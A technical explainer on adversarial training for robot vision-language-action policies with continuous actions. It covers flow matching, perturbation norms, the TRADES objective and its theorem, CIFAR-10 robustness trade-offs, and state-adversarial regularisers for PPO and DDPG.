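# Adversarial training of continuous robot actions with the TRADES objective

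## Robot policies with continuous actions and how they are perturbed

Adversarial training makes a neural network less sensitive to disturbances. Each training step searches, within a fixed limit, for the small change to the data that does the most harm, then trains the network on the changed data as well. TRADES, an objective of this kind devised for image classifiers, adds to the ordinary training loss a penalty for the worst change in output that a small perturbation can cause. Robotics researchers have since adopted it, and *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that control robot arms. These models output real numbers for how far to move and turn the hand, rather than a label. Unlike a classifier's output, a robot's action also changes what its cameras show next. In this closed-loop operation, errors can build up over a task, or the robot can correct them along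 the way.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the function, here always a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to the action it takes. The largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters that receives two or three images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles at each decision. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) represents the action of a typical arm as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one that opens or closes the gripper.

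Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times while the system records each observation o and the action a that the person chose. Training then adjusts the network until its output for o is close to a, as in ordinary supervised learning with a as the label. The recordings cover only the situations that skilled people get into. A small error takes the robot slightly outside them, where the network's next output is less reliable, and the robot strays further. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) treats these compounding errors as the main challenge for imitation. If the policy errs with a small probability p at each of T steps, and an error can spoil every later step, the expected number of spoiled steps can reach about pT²/2. Guo and colleagues use this quadratic growth to explain why VLAs tolerate so little error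 in their actions.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and changes to increase the expected sum of rewards, called the return. Because the policy makes its own mistakes during training, it also gets practice in the states that follow them.

One remedy for compounding error is to make decisions less often. The 2023 work on bimanual manipulation introduced a policy that predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, from one observation. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) describes the benefit as a shorter effective decision horizon, since a task of several hundred movements then contains only a few dozen decisions or fewer. π0 predicts chunks of 50 actions, which last one second at its top rate of 50 actions a second. The robot need not execute the full chunk. In OpenTau, a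 software library with its own version of π0, the model always predicts the full chunk, and a separate setting fixes how many of the actions the robot executes before the model receives a new observation. While the robot is executing a chunk, new camera images do not affect its movement.

### Continuous actions and actions cut into tokens

Many VLAs grew out of language models, which produce text by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to get actions out of such a model is to turn actions into tokens. For each action dimension, *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the interval between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, then replaces the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. The model then trains like a language model, with a cross-entropy loss on the next token. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action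 Models* (2025) describes a more compact encoding, FAST+, which compresses the actions with a discrete cosine transform and then merges frequent patterns into single tokens.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct bin. The loss is therefore the same whether the remaining probability went to the neighbouring bin or to the far end of the range, even though the robot would move very differently. A model with continuous outputs has a loss that grows with distance from the correct action, usually the squared error. This is convenient for adversarial training because the loss changes smoothly with the action, so its gradient shows in which direction a slight change would do the most harm. With tokens, a slight change to the action either leaves the bin as it was or flips it to the next one.

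### Flow matching

A policy trained with squared error can average different valid actions into one that fails. Suppose half the demonstrations grasp a cup from the left and half from the right. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, which runs the hand into the cup. A continuous policy therefore needs a way to produce one grasp or the other. Flow matching, the method used in π0, does this by starting from random noise and moving it step by step to an action.

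Let A be a demonstrated action (or chunk), z a sample of Gaussian noise of the same size, and τ a number between 0 and 1. The training input is a point on the straight line between the two:

x = τA + (1 − τ)z

At τ = 0 this is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the action. As τ grows, x moves with the constant velocity A − z, and that is the target. The network v receives x, τ and the observation o, and training minimises the squared error

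‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − z)‖²

averaged over demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ. To produce an action, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocity from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Black and colleagues use ten steps, each of which adds 0.1 times the predicted velocity. In one dimension, with z = −0.4 and A = 0.6, the target velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 lead from −0.4 to 0.6.

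When the policy is in use, there is no A to aim for. The paths of many noise-action pairs pass through or close to the same x, so the network's best output there is the average of their velocities. Near the start, this average points towards the middle of all the plausible actions. Later, the position of x shows which action it is approaching, and the velocity turns towards that action, left or right of the cup depending on the starting noise. Averaging therefore does little harm here, although it ruins direct regression.

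Papers and code differ on the sign of the target. From here on, the target is A − z, as above, which is also the convention in *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026). Black and colleagues print the target as noise minus action, but their sampler starts at the noise and adds the velocity, so the two formulas, taken literally, would move the sample away from the action. Guo and colleagues print the same target. OpenTau's code also uses noise minus action, but it is consistent because time runs backwards, with the noise at time 1 and a negative step. These differences need not affect published results, since reversing the sign of both the network's output and its target leaves the squared error unchanged, but they can cause mistakes when someone combines formulas from two sources. For example, Guo and colleagues' pseudocode draws τ from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, which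 favours values near 1. In OpenTau's reversed time, those values correspond to the noisy samples, which Black and colleagues want to emphasise, but in the interpolation that Guo and colleagues print, they correspond to nearly finished actions.

### How large a perturbation may be

A worst-case perturbation only makes sense if its size is limited. The usual limit is a norm ball, the set of all perturbations δ whose size ‖δ‖, in some chosen norm, is at most a radius ε. Under the maximum norm, ℓ∞, the size of δ is its largest absolute component, so each number in the action can shift by up to ε independently of the others, and the "ball" is a cube. Under the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, the squares of the components can sum to at most ε², so a large shift in one component leaves less room for shifts in the others. The same radius can therefore allow very different perturbations under the two norms. For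 example, a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 components, and shifting all of them by 0.03 gives a perturbation of size 0.03 in ℓ∞ and about 0.56 in ℓ2.

Guo and colleagues train with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 on the action. For an action scaled to run from −1 to 1, that is 1.5 per cent of the range in either direction (they equate 0.05 with 2.5 per cent). The physical size of the perturbation depends on the robot. If the value 1 stands for a movement of 5 centimetres in one step, 0.03 is 1.5 millimetres. An error of that size is mostly harmless in a single step, but if it has the same sign in each of 50 steps and nothing corrects it, the hand ends up 7.5 centimetres from where it should be. Errors of the same size with random signs would typically leave it about one centimetre off.

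The size of a perturbation can also be measured in action-token bins. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) scales OpenVLA's actions to the range from −1 to 1 and assigns them to 256 bins, each just under 0.008 wide. Wang and colleagues give a similar figure and judge that a slip into the adjacent bin has minimal effect on a real robot. A shift of 0.03 spans almost four bins.

The scale of a perturbation matters as much as the choice of norm. OpenTau's code normalises the actions with dataset statistics before computing the loss, and converts the model's output back to the robot's own units afterwards. A radius of 0.03 inside the loss can therefore differ in physical size from a disturbance of 0.03 on the command sent to the motors.

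### Before the policy acts, or after

Perturbations can enter at two points relevant here, the first of which is the camera image. Noise η corrupts the image o before it reaches the policy π, so the robot carries out π(o + η). Whether the noise does any harm depends on π. If the policy's output hardly varies between the clean and the noisy image, the robot moves almost as it would have anyway, and the noise has little effect. Training can aim for this insensitivity. The perturbation can also be easy to see. Wang and colleagues placed a small colourful patch in the camera's view and drove the failure rate on simulated tasks as high as 100 per cent. Such a patch can change a few pixels by any amount, whereas a norm ball allows a limited change to all of them.

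Now take a motor whose zero point has drifted. The policy computes the right action, and the arm carries out π(o) + δ. Within that step no property of π can remove δ, because the policy's output was complete before the error arose. What the policy can do is react afterwards, when the next image and the next joint angles show the hand in the wrong place, and with action chunks that moment comes only after the robot has executed its share of the current chunk. (A policy can also act with some margin beforehand, for instance by approaching a cup with the gripper wide open. This makes an error cheaper but does not undo it.)

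The policy must also have learnt how to make a late correction. Black and colleagues point out that training only on high-quality demonstrations does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes, since such data rarely contain any. Guo and colleagues saw the result on a real arm. When they disturbed its motor calibration and serial communication, policies without robust training failed to grasp a bowl precisely and occasionally knocked it over.

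Observation perturbations and action perturbations are clearly distinct in the formulas, but less so over a whole task. If a noisy image changes the policy's output, the robot takes a wrong action, and from then on it is in the same situation as after a motor error.

### Clean and robust performance, and the LIBERO benchmark

Clean performance is the success rate, or in reinforcement learning the return, when nothing is perturbed. Robust performance is the same quantity under a stated set of perturbations, measured either as the mean over randomly drawn perturbations (the average case) or as the lowest value that any perturbation in the set can produce (the worst case). Adversarial training searches for worst cases, but robotics papers mostly report averages. Guo and colleagues, for example, define robustness as an expectation over perturbations.

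Their experiments, like many others on VLAs, use *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated manipulation tasks built to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction, such as opening the top drawer of a cabinet and putting a bowl in it, and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by remote control. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing, which is either the spatial arrangement (for example, the robot must pick the correct one of two identical bowls by its location), the objects, or the goal. The remaining 100 tasks mix all three kinds of variation, and ten of them, called LIBERO-Long, are longer. Later work on VLAs often uses only the three small suites and LIBERO-Long, 40 tasks in all. A trial succeeds once the simulator finds that all of the task's conditions hold, such as "the drawer is open" and "the bowl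 is in the drawer", and there is no partial credit.

The success rates that Guo and colleagues report for π0 without robust training depend heavily on the measure used. On LIBERO, the rate is 96.0 per cent without perturbation, 62.6 per cent averaged over 17 kinds of perturbation to images, instructions, surroundings and actions, and 20.8 per cent for the most harmful kind, pixels stuck at extreme values. Even this last figure is an average over randomly placed bad pixels, not over the most damaging ones.

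When its actions are perturbed, π0 has a success rate of 63.5 per cent under random noise of up to 0.04 in each component, but 23.0 per cent under a constant offset of 0.03. This is partly because the offset is larger on average, since uniform noise of up to 0.04 has a mean size of only 0.02. The offset also pushes in the same direction at every step, so its effects add up until the policy corrects them. Because the offset is one corner of the ℓ∞ cube of radius 0.03, the worst-case success rate of π0 over that cube can be no higher than 23.0 per cent on this test. Choosing the direction of the disturbance afresh at each step might lower the rate considerably further.

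## The TRADES objective and what it proves for classifiers

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES so that one number controls how much accuracy on clean images the training loss trades for accuracy on perturbed ones. They derived this loss by splitting a classifier's worst-case error into two parts, finding an upper bound for each that gradient descent can reduce, and adding the bounds.

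### Natural error and boundary error

Take a classifier that chooses between two classes, −1 and +1. For an input x, such as an image, the network outputs a single number f(x), and the sign of this number is the predicted class. If y is the true class, the prediction is right when f(x)y is positive. The inputs where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. An attacker may replace x with any x′ in the norm ball of radius ε around it. Zhang and colleagues work with these error rates:

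- The natural error R_nat is the probability that f(x) has the wrong sign.
- The robust error R_rob is the probability that f(x′) has the wrong sign for at least one x′ in the ball.
- The boundary error R_bdy is the probability that f(x) has the right sign but x lies within ε of the decision boundary.

They are related by

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f)

The ball around x contains x, so every natural error is also a robust error. Any other robust error is an input that the classifier classifies correctly until the attacker moves it across the decision boundary.

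Lowering one part can raise the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1, the class is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on for ten strips. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, matches the strips exactly and makes no mistakes on clean data. But every point lies within 0.1 of a strip of the other class, so the attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the data, but the attacker cannot make it any worse because it has no decision boundary.

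| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The constant classifier therefore has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, even though it ignores its input. This happens because the robust error keeps the original label y for the moved point x′. In the example, a move of 0.1 can take x into the other class, and when the Bayes classifier predicts that class, the robust error counts the prediction as wrong.

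### From counted errors to a training loss

None of these error rates can serve directly as a training loss. Each is an average of zeros and ones (a 0-1 error) that usually stays the same when the network's weights change slightly, so its gradient is usually zero. The usual substitute is a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y), such as the hinge loss max(1 − f(x)y, 0), which is high when f(x)y is negative and falls as f(x)y grows.

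The theory requires a classification-calibrated surrogate loss φ. Suppose a share p of the inputs at x are positive, with p ≠ 1/2. A score a then has expected loss pφ(a) + (1 − p)φ(−a). Calibration means that the lowest expected loss is strictly higher when a must be zero or have the sign of the rarer class than when a can take any value. Without this property, a network could minimise the surrogate and still predict the rarer class.

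For a calibrated φ, there is a function ψ such that if the natural error exceeds its minimum by θ, the expected surrogate loss exceeds its minimum by at least ψ(θ). An expected surrogate loss close to its minimum therefore guarantees a natural error close to its minimum. Zhang and colleagues took this step from a 2006 paper by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an expected loss within 0.05 of its minimum guarantees a natural error within 5 percentage points of its minimum.

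The paper's own contribution is the bound on the boundary error. This error is at most the probability that x lies near the decision boundary, whether or not the prediction there is right, so the label y drops out of the bound. If x is near the boundary, some x′ in the ball around it gets the opposite sign, which makes the product f(x)f(x′) negative. Dividing the product by a positive number λ does not change its sign. Every surrogate φ in the paper equals 1 at zero and decreases as its argument increases, so φ is at least 1 whenever its argument is negative. The largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over the ball is therefore never smaller than the indicator it replaces, which is 1 if x is near the boundary and 0 otherwise.

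### Theorem 3.1 and its premises

Write S(f) for the expected surrogate loss of the network on clean data, S_min for its lowest possible value and R_min for the lowest possible natural error. Putting the bounds together gives Theorem 3.1:

R_rob(f) − R_min ≤ ψ⁻¹(S(f) − S_min) + E[max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)]

Here E is the average over the data, and the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x. In words, a classifier's worst-case error can exceed the best achievable clean error only by as much as two quantities allow. One is how far its clean loss is from the optimum, and the other is how much its output can change within the ball. The inequality holds for every f, every data distribution and every positive λ, provided that:

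- the error is a 0-1 error between two classes, so that each prediction is simply right or wrong;
- the classifier has a decision boundary, and a perturbation does harm by carrying the input across it;
- the surrogate φ is non-negative and classification-calibrated, with φ(0) at least 1;
- the perturbation acts on the input, stays within the ball and leaves the label as it was.

The theorem as stated does not cover continuous actions, because they vary in accuracy and have no boundary between right and wrong.

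Zhang and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this kind can hold for all distributions and all classifiers. For any size of the gap R_rob − R_min, they construct a distribution on two points, a classifier and a λ that make the bound as close to exact as one likes. The bound may still be loose for a real network. They tested it on a small network that tells handwritten ones from threes, and the two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. But the robust error they measured was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error. Because this problem is so easy, the test cannot show how loose the bound would be on a harder one.

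### The objective

The bound suggests a training loss: the surrogate on the clean sample plus the worst-case term. For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues use

L(f(x), y) + β max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is now the vector of class probabilities and L is the cross-entropy. The robustness weight β equals 1/λ, with λ moved from inside the surrogate to the outside. The first part rewards correct answers on clean data. The second, called the consistency term, is the penalty on the worst change in output.

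The proof does not fully carry over to this loss. The loss omits ψ⁻¹, and the choice of β has to compensate. Zhang and colleagues describe both the extension to many classes and the search for x′ by projected gradient descent as heuristics. If the search misses the worst x′, the computed consistency term is too low. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee that the robust error is small.

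The consistency term does not contain y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled data. Zhang and colleagues point out that additional unlabelled images would improve its estimate. For a robot policy that learns from demonstrations, the corresponding data would be camera images without recorded actions.

### Four objectives side by side

Several other objectives use perturbed samples and are easy to confuse with TRADES. The table gives each one in the same notation, along with the quantity that x′ is chosen to increase.

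| Objective | Loss for one sample | x′ maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | L(f(x′), y) | L(f(x′), y) |
| Mixture of clean and adversarial loss | L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y) | L(f(x′), y) |
| Adversarial logit pairing | αL(f(x′), y) + (1 − α)L(f(x), y) + β‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ | L(f(x′), y) |
| TRADES | L(f(x), y) + βL(f(x), f(x′)) | L(f(x), f(x′)) |

Plain adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues established in 2017, trains only on the perturbed sample x′, using the adversarial loss L(f(x′), y) to compare the network's output with the true label y. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, obtained better results when they added the ordinary loss on the clean sample x, which helps to maintain accuracy on clean samples. Their method, logit pairing, also adds a penalty on the distance between the logits for x and x′, the raw scores that the network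 converts into probabilities. They reason that the label alone gives the network no information that x′ is closer to x than to any other image of the same class.

TRADES has no adversarial loss term. It uses the label only in the loss on the clean sample, and x′ is the point where the output differs most from the clean output, regardless of the label. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and has the same output throughout the ball, an adversarial loss term would be −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and would push the network towards the correct class. The consistency term would be zero, so only the clean loss could correct the mistake. The constant classifier in the strips example is such a network.

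In the published algorithm, the gradient of the consistency term passes through both the clean output f(x) and the perturbed output f(x′), so training can narrow the gap by moving the clean output towards the perturbed one. If the perturbed output is less confident, this makes the clean prediction less confident too. An adversarial loss term moves outputs only towards the label.

Zhang and colleagues compared three of the four objectives on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack could change every pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Plain adversarial training reached 87.30 per cent clean accuracy and 47.04 per cent robust accuracy. An earlier method that combines the clean loss with an adversarial loss term reached 85.25 and 45.89 per cent. TRADES with β = 1 did better than either on both measures,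 with 88.64 and 49.14 per cent. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92 per cent and increased robust accuracy to 56.61 per cent.

Results for logit pairing show that such numbers can mislead. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for a smaller version of the dataset. Its robust accuracy was 31.8 per cent under a 10-step attack, but only 3.6 per cent when the attack took 400 larger steps from each of 100 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, adding logit pairing to training on a mixture of clean and adversarial loss raised robust accuracy by about three percentage points, and Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether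 even this gain was real. A penalty on output differences can make the loss surface around an image so uneven that a gradient search gets stuck, and the network then looks more robust than it is. TRADES also penalises output differences, so it needs the same scrutiny. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with 1,000 steps instead of 20, robust accuracy at β = 6 fell only from 56.61 to 56.43 per cent.

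### The price on CIFAR-10

The 2019 paper also shows what happens when only β changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with ten values of β from 0.1 to 5 and attacked each version with a 20-step search at radius 0.031. Seven of the ten are enough to show the pattern:

| β = 1/λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
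| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy for a robust gain of 0.4, and that gain is within the reported uncertainty of the two values. The trade-off also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09 to 95.65 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

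On the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests networks with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, the best CIFAR-10 network now has 73.71 per cent robust accuracy at radius 8/255 and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy. (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63 per cent robust accuracy for a network with random components, but under a different attack protocol.) The 2019 TRADES network scores 53.08 per cent on the leaderboard, which is lower than in its own paper but well above the 44.04 per cent of Madry and colleagues' network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) also used TRADES to train the leading network, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with β = 5, a far larger architecture and 300 million synthetic images. It has higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2019 network, so the sweep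 shows the trade-off between the two for only one network and one dataset, and the trade-off can improve when these change.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. For CIFAR-10 at this radius, the robust networks' clean accuracy was still 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

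The example with the strips offers one explanation, but it requires perturbations that change the true class. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that people cannot see the perturbations in image experiments, so a human viewer would be both accurate and robust, and the data would not force a choice between the two. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test of this by showing people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 per cent of attacked images. The explanation therefore partly applies to real photographs, but it can account for only about 10 of the 26 percentage points between the leading network and perfect robust accuracy.

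Raghunathan and colleagues blame limited data instead, and they show the mechanism in linear regression, where the output is a real number. Suppose the true rule is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, without noise, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets w₁ and w₂ to 0. If we add a second point, (1, 1, 0), with its correct label, 1, the learner sets both weights to 0.5. The estimate of w₁ has improved, but w₂, which was right, is now off by 0.5. If the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁ in the data the model will meet, the average squared error on clean inputs goes up. Clean performance gets worse because the data don't determine all the weights, even though the extra point is correct and a model with no error of either kind is available.

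If this explanation is right, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training should narrow as data grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Their remedy is robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinarily trained one. They prove that this removes the trade-off for noiseless linear regression. For neural networks they have only experiments, in which robust self-training gave lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training at every size of labelled dataset they tried.

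## Keeping the action stable when the observation is perturbed

The consistency term in TRADES compares the class probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs. A robot policy with continuous outputs has no classes, so it needs a different distance. It also needs a different justification, because the theorem behind TRADES depends on a decision boundary. Reinforcement learning offers candidates for both. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as finding the policy with the highest return when an adversary picks the worst allowed observation at every step. The adversary changes only what the policy sees, not the actual positions of the robot and the objects around it.

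### Distances between actions

A deterministic policy π outputs one action for each observation. If s is the clean observation and ŝ the perturbed one, the obvious way to measure how much the action changes is the distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ or its square.

Such a penalty can make a policy steadier by weakening its response to the observation, even when that response was correct, and the effect depends on whether the distance is squared. Suppose the observation is a single number s and the correct action is k*s, with k* positive. The policy outputs ks, so a perturbation of up to ε changes its action by up to |k|ε. Training minimises the mean squared error plus β times the penalty, which is either this maximum change or its square. Let s² average 1, with ε = 0.1 and β = 10. With the squared penalty, the best k is k*/1.1, about 9 per cent below the correct value. With the unsquared penalty, the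 best k is k* − 0.5, or zero if k* is below 0.5. If k* is 2, the best k is therefore 1.82 with the squared penalty and 1.5 with the unsquared one. If k* is 0.4, the corresponding values are 0.36 and 0.

Many reinforcement learning policies are stochastic. The network outputs a mean action μ(s), and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ so that the robot tries different actions. The distance must then compare two distributions, p for the clean observation and q for the perturbed one. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln p(a) − ln q(a) over actions a drawn from p. It equals the cross-entropy between p and q minus the entropy of p, so it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

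For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence has a simple form. Let m = μ(ŝ) − μ(s) be the shift of the mean, and write an action drawn from p as a = μ(s) + e, where the noise e averages to zero. The normalising constants of the two densities cancel, which leaves

ln p(a) − ln q(a) = ½(e − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(e − m) − ½eᵀΣ⁻¹e = ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m − eᵀΣ⁻¹m

The last term averages to zero, so

KL(p‖q) = ½mᵀΣ⁻¹m

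For a single action dimension with standard deviation σ, this is m²/(2σ²), or half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.05 gives 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.0025/0.5 = 0.005 when σ is 0.5.

The shift is the same in both cases, but the second penalty is 25 times smaller. A policy that can widen its own noise can therefore lower the penalty without becoming any steadier. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, and the ordinary training loss usually counteracts the widening because noisier actions tend to earn less reward. But a falling KL penalty alone does not mean that the actions have become more stable. If the robot later executes the mean action without noise, the shift is still 0.05. The problem remains if the noise varies with the observation, because the KL divergence then also penalises a difference in noise between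 s and ŝ, but not noise that is wide everywhere.

### From a shift in action to lost return

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out how much reward a change in action can lose over a whole task. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. They add an adversary that replaces the state s with some ŝ from an allowed set before the policy sees it. The policy acts on ŝ, but the next state still depends on s. In their locomotion experiments, s is a list of measurements of a simulated body, and the allowed set is an ℓ∞ ball around the normalised measurements.

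One of their examples has three states and two actions, and the right choice of action earns a reward of 1 at every step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ = 0.99, so the best possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The optimal policy achieves this from every state. An adversary that can present any state as any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its return to zero. A policy that ignores its observation and picks actions at random earns 50 with or without the adversary, so an attacker can't make it worse, as with the constant classifier in the strips example. It is also the extreme case of a policy that widens its noise.

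The general result bounds the lost return by the total variation distance between action distributions. This distance, D, is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a corrected version of the bound:

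J(π) − J_adv(π) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × E[D(s)]

J(π) is the expected return without an adversary, and J_adv(π) is the return under the worst one. R is the largest absolute reward, and D(s) is the largest total variation distance that the adversary can cause at s. E averages over the states that the policy visits without an adversary, with later states discounted.

A short argument gives the same constant by comparing two runs of the policy from the same start, one with clean observations and one with perturbed observations. While both runs are in the same state s, their actions can be drawn so that they match with probability at least 1 − D(s), in which case the runs stay together. Once the actions differ, in the worst case the clean run receives reward R at every later step and the attacked run receives −R, so their discounted returns from that step on differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ). The discounted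 probabilities of separating at each step sum to at most E[D(s)]/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by 2R/(1 − γ) gives the bound. Errors in behaviour cloning grow quadratically for the same reason.

The 2020 bound has the constant 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], which the corrected formula changes to 2R[1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ)²]. At γ = 0.99 the constants are 19,802R and 20,000R, so the correction hardly matters in practice. The new bound also replaces the maximum of D over all possible states with the average over visited states, which is a more useful change because training can estimate that average.

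Both versions of the bound are very loose for continuous actions. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no adversary can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound falls below 200 only when the average D is below 0.01, which for a single action dimension with σ = 0.1 is a mean shift of about 0.0025. A shift of 0.05 gives a D of about 0.20 and a bound of almost 4,000. The bound is this loose because the argument above treats any difference between the two actions as a complete failure, even if the hand ends up a fraction of a millimetre away. The bound is a reason to penalise changes in the action distribution, but it does not guarantee a useful level of return. Zhang, Chen and colleagues can certify for some policies that the action moves by no more than a given amount, but they consider a certified return impossible for most tasks because the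 dynamics and rewards are too complex.

### The state-adversarial regulariser for PPO and DDPG

Zhang, Chen and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty for several learning algorithms. One of them is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a stochastic policy in small steps, using trajectories that the current policy has just produced. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so they replace it with a larger quantity, since D is never more than √(KL/2). For the shift of 0.05 at σ = 0.1, this gives 0.25, compared with a true D of about 0.20. With Gaussian noise whose covariance does not depend on the state, the penalty at a state s is

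½ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where the maximum runs over all allowed ŝ. The algorithm, SA-PPO, sums this over the states in the sampled trajectories, multiplies the sum by a robustness weight and adds it to the PPO loss. It needs no recorded target action, so the penalty has the same form as the consistency term in TRADES, with the reward taking the place of the label in the other part of the loss.

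Zhang, Chen and colleagues write the penalty as a function of the weights that produce the mean. If the code also treats Σ as a constant when it computes the penalty's gradient, that gradient does not directly widen the noise. The penalty would still weaken if the noise widened for another reason.

The second algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains a deterministic policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the return after a given action in a given state. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. For a deterministic policy, total variation is useless as a distance, because it jumps to 1 as soon as the two actions differ at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore consider a smoothed policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation σ to each action. For small shifts, the total variation distance is then proportional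 to the distance between the two actions. SA-DDPG penalises

√(2/π)/σ × max ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

summed over a batch of sampled states. (The factor √(2/π) is twice what the usual definition of total variation gives. This has no effect on training, because the robustness weight can absorb any constant.) Since σ is fixed, the policy cannot lower this penalty by becoming noisier. In return, the bound applies only to a policy that actually adds the noise when it runs.

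The two penalties also treat small shifts differently. SA-PPO squares the shift, so a shift ten times smaller gives a penalty a hundred times smaller, and the incentive to remove it fades. SA-DDPG does not square the shift, so the incentive stays the same down to zero, as in the example with the gain k. For video games with a few discrete actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use another penalty, which falls to a fixed minimum once the preferred action is safely ahead of the others for every allowed ŝ. They note that this is close to classification. A continuous action has no such margin, so every shift adds to the penalty.

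"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" cites the TRADES paper and notes that its own PPO penalty looks similar to the TRADES consistency term. But it derives the penalty from an analysis of the state-adversarial process and points out that TRADES was not about reinforcement learning. There was also a practical reason not to copy adversarial training from classification. Training PPO directly on attacked observations made returns on clean observations collapse in the paper's locomotion tests.

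### A smoothness penalty with a different purpose

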